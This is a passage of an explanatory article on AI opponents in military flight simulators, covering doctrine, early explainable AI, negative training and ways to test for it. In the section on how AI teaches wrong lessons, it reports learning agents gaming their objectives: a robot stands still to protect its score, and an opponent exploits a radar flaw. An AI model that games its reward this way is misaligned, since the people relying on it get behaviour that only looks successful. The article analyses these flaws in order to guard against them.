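Instructors also want opponents to stay within known tactics. Petty sorted the behaviour a simulated force might learn into three categories. "Improved" behaviour is new but follows the enemy's doctrine, meaning its official way of fighting. "Altered" behaviour breaks doctrine but is something a person might do. "Martian" behaviour is something no person would plausibly do. He considered one case arguably Martian, in which an algorithm won a space-battle tournament with a fleet that looked quite unlike any human design.

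Doctrine is an imperfect limit on simulated opponents, though, because real enemies make mistakes and improvise. Toubman and colleagues warned that opponents modelled on doctrine can be too good to be realistic. A trainee who had faced only textbook attacks might be slow to exploit a clumsy one.

These demands are easier to reconcile if the opponent is predictable to only one side, like the drone that guarded gates from a secret list. The instructor could set the type of attack, the area and the level of skill, and leave the route and timing to the software. The instructor could also choose from several opponents for each lesson. Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*, a contractor's account of US Air Force research, describes tests of seven AI pilots in more than 70 scenarios. The AI pilots varied greatly on 11 measures, including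 kill ratios and how often they shot at their own side, so an instructor could use a weak one for beginners and a strong one for experts.

### The first "explainable AI"

The phrase "explainable AI" is often traced to army training software. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used it for part of Full Spectrum Command, a simulation in which a US Army captain commands about 120 soldiers in a town. DARPA's programme of the same name began in 2017. The idea is older than the phrase, since medical programs such as Mycin could explain their diagnoses in the 1970s.

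The captain gives orders to platoons, and the software breaks each order into smaller tasks. To clear a building, for example, one squad surrounds it while the rest go in, floor by floor and room by room. With so many steps between an order and a soldier's movements, users might feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the AI for failures that were their own fault.

The software therefore recorded thousands or tens of thousands of events in each mission. During the replay, the captain could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The program answered by filling in a prepared sentence with data from the log. For example, the answer might be that the platoon's mission was to clear a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

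These answers were faithful because they came from the record of what the software had done, but they were shallow. The program could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault, because its programmers had given it the order of the steps without the reasons. An earlier system called Debrief, which van Lent and colleagues describe, gave deeper explanations of simulated pilots' decisions. It recalled the situation at the moment of a decision, changed one detail at a time, and checked which changes would have altered the decision.

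Early versions of Full Spectrum Command also explained what squads and four-man fire teams were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. Removing them hid the fault without fixing it, though the mismatch may have done little harm to trainees because it wasn't visible in what the soldiers did on screen.

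When the Army Research Institute evaluated the software in 2003, 60% of soldiers thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not cover the explanations, so they are not evidence that explaining simulated soldiers' behaviour helps anyone learn. A follow-up, *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, concluded that software needs a model of the behaviour to answer "how" and "why" questions, which are sometimes the most useful.

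More recent designs also try to record the reasons. In *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations*, Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues (2024) proposed opponents that estimate risks and opportunities for each aircraft, each group and the whole team. If the risk to a group passes a set limit, the group looks for a new plan. The software stores each decision with the figures behind it, so an instructor could show that a group had turned back because the risk was too high. Instructors could also change the limits to create cautious and reckless opponents, which would give trainees variety that is easy to explain. The researchers had not yet tested this concept on trainees.

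### What counts as negative training

Negative training makes people perform worse at the real task than they would have without it. Training that has no effect on their performance wastes time and money but is not negative.

The transfer effectiveness ratio distinguishes the two:

ratio = (real sorties the control group needs − real sorties the simulator group needs) / simulator sessions

The control group trains only in real aircraft. Both groups continue until they reach the same standard.

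| Group | Simulator sessions | Real sorties needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 10 | – |
| Useful simulator | 5 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Useless simulator | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful simulator | 5 | 12 | −0.4 |

Each session in the harmful simulator adds 0.4 of a sortie to the training pilots still need. A small positive ratio can be worthwhile if simulator time is cheap. For example, if a session costs a tenth as much as a sortie, it saves money at any ratio above 0.1.

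Povenmire and Roscoe used this kind of design at the University of Illinois in 1971–72. They randomly assigned beginners to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, then had them finish training in a light aircraft. Testing several durations is useful because the first few hours may help much more than later ones. In principle, a simulator could help for three hours and be harmful after ten, once trainees had adapted to its peculiarities.

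Negative ratios are hard to confirm in small trials. Suppose the number of sorties trainees need has a standard deviation of three. With eight people in each group, a difference of two sorties or more would appear about one time in five even if the simulator had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two sorties, researchers would need about 36 people in each group.

Simulator training can also teach a dangerous habit even when the ratio is positive. In November 2001, the pilot flying American Airlines Flight 587, a civilian Airbus, met turbulence from the aircraft ahead and pushed the rudder hard in both directions. The rudder broke off and the plane crashed. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) quotes the American accident investigators, who found that an unrealistic simulator exercise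 "might have had the unintended consequence of providing pilots with negative training". The exercise could have led the pilot to associate such turbulence with aggressive recoveries. Simulators had probably made him a better pilot in most other ways, and a ratio based on total training time would not have revealed this problem.

### How AI could teach the wrong lesson

**An AI opponent can exploit a flaw in the simulator.** Suppose simulated missiles always lose an aircraft that flies below 100 feet, because programmers modelled radar echoes from the ground too crudely. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning may start diving below that height whenever a trainee fires at it. Trainees then learn to hold their fire until it climbs, and in a real fight they would pass up good shots.

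Learning software does find such loopholes. In one of Petty's experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to explore hostile ground learned to avoid damage by standing still for as long as the rules allowed. It exploited the scoring rather than a mistake in the physics, but the result was just as useless. Van Oijen and Toubman also found that some simulation software becomes inaccurate when it runs faster than real time, which is how engineers prefer to run it for reinforcement learning. An opponent trained this way could therefore learn to fight in slightly different physics from what the trainees will experience.

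**Trainees learn to beat the AI's habits.** If a simulated opponent always retreats after firing its last long-range missile, trainees learn to count its missiles and then chase it. A human enemy might keep a missile back, or retreat to lead them towards another enemy. Opponents trained by machine learning can have such habits too, because a network may respond to similar situations in much the same way once engineers freeze its parameters.

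**A simulated teammate differs from the real one.** According to Pennings and colleagues, negative transfer is most likely when two tasks look alike but differ in an important way. Pilots have carried habits from one aircraft to another with a similar cockpit but slightly different procedures. The same could happen with an unmanned wingman that responds to a lost radio link by slowing down in the simulator but by climbing in real flight. Even a simulated wingman that starts as a perfect copy may mislead trainees if developers retrain the real system without updating the simulator.

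**Unrealistic exercises can teach too much trust.** When threats are rare, as they usually are at sea, most of a detector's alarms are false. A crew trained in an exercise full of threats would have good reason to believe nearly every alarm, but the same habit on patrol could lead them to trust false ones. It could also add to the automation bias that experiments have found. Nextgov's interview with Morrison includes a similar warning that trainees who get used to flawless AI may struggle when conditions vary.

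The evidence for these claims is uneven.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Practice at one task can make people worse at another | Measured, mostly in laboratories |
| Simulator training contributed to the Flight 587 crash | Investigators judged it possible |
| Learning software exploits loopholes in simulations | Observed, as with Petty's robot |
| Opponents that break doctrine or behave like Martians cause negative training | Petty's warning |
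| Trainees who learn an AI's habits do worse against people | Plausible inference |
| A simulated teammate that differs from the real one causes mistakes | Inference from pilots who changed aircraft |
| Flawless AI in exercises leads to over-reliance | A supplier's warning |

Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, in fields such as aviation, office work and language learning. Most took place in laboratories and had little relevance to professionals, so the researchers interviewed ten training experts, one of them from military aviation. The experts worried about rushed courses, instructors who don't understand the limits of a simulator, and how to place trainees in realistic danger. All ten agreed that hardly anyone in their fields measures the effects of training, partly because rules make so much training compulsory. The shortage of measured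 cases is therefore weak evidence that negative training is rare.

### Preventing it

Expert review is the most obvious safeguard. Instructors can recognise a manoeuvre that no pilot would fly, as one did in Toubman's test. But the five instructors in that test agreed only moderately and found some statements hard to judge, such as whether the aircraft flew in a physically realistic way. Each also watched only ten recordings, because reviewing all 33 would have taken too long. If an opponent makes a strange move in one fight out of 50, a reviewer who watches ten fights has only about an 18% chance of seeing it.

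Reviewers may also miss a tactic that looks sensible but works only because of a flaw in the simulator. For example, real pilots dive to escape missiles, so a reviewer may not question an AI opponent that does the same. Engineers could test for this by running the opponent in a second simulator with independently written physics. If it wins 80% of its fights in the first and 45% in the second, it may have been relying on a flaw, and the engineers should find out which tactic stopped working.

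Limits on what the opponent can learn reduce the number of surprises. Toubman's method could only choose among rules that people had written, and engineers can freeze an opponent before a course so that every class faces the same one. They could also subtract points for breaking doctrine, but a penalty is weaker than a ban. If a win earns 1 point and each breach of doctrine loses 0.05, the opponent still raises its average score with any breach that increases its chance of winning by more than five percentage points. Bans also have a drawback, because an opponent that can never do anything new will eventually become as easy to anticipate as a scripted one.

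Debriefs that explain why simulated opponents acted as they did could correct false lessons before trainees leave. An instructor who learns that an opponent dived because the simulation's missiles lose their targets below 100 feet can tell the class that real missiles don't, and report the flaw. With a behaviour tree or a rule list, the software can show which condition led to the dive. With a neural network, the instructor would depend on a post-hoc explanation, which might be unfaithful. Even an accurate one, such as "low altitude raised the expected reward", would help only an instructor who knew enough about real missiles to suspect a flaw. NLR offers a version of Smart Bandits that lets instructors inspect the opponents' "mental states" during an exercise. That should make it easier to pause the exercise and explain a strange move immediately, though trainees may then learn less about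 coping with surprise.

Planned failures, such as the false recommendations and sensor faults suggested earlier, are the best way to correct exercises that run too smoothly. These failures have to be more common than in real life, or trainees would rarely see one, but this could teach trainees to distrust equipment that usually works. Instructors can reduce the risk by telling trainees the real failure rate and by including many sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Pennings and colleagues cite research by Landman and others in which both too little and too much variety in practice could lead to negative transfer, so adding failures does not always improve training.

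A failure exercise should also reward crews for continuing to use whatever parts of the system are still reliable. If one of five sensors fails, a crew that stops using all five has learned the wrong lesson. Instructors could score how quickly the crew notices the fault, whether it identifies which information is now unreliable, and whether it keeps using the rest.

Only a transfer test can show whether any of these measures works. To test a learned opponent, an air force could randomly assign trainees to practise against it, practise against a scripted opponent, or have no simulator sessions. All the trainees would then fly against experienced pilots playing the enemy, and judges who didn't know how each trainee had practised would score them. If the trainees who faced the learned opponent did worse than those who faced the scripted one, the air force should prefer the script. The learned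 opponent would have caused negative training only if its trainees did worse than those who had no simulator sessions.

The judges should score particular skills as well as wins, since a trainee might win more fights overall while getting worse at deciding when to fire. The final fights could take place in another simulator if real sorties were too expensive or dangerous, but a flaw common to both simulators would go unnoticed. The air force would have to repeat at least part of the test after a major update to the opponent.

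With 36 people in each group, such a trial would need 108 trainees. Toubman had difficulty finding 17 pilots, so small air forces would probably have to share a trial. They could also test one narrow skill at a time, such as when to fire at a diving aircraft. Each trainee could then make dozens of attempts, which would make individual scores more precise and reduce the number of trainees needed.
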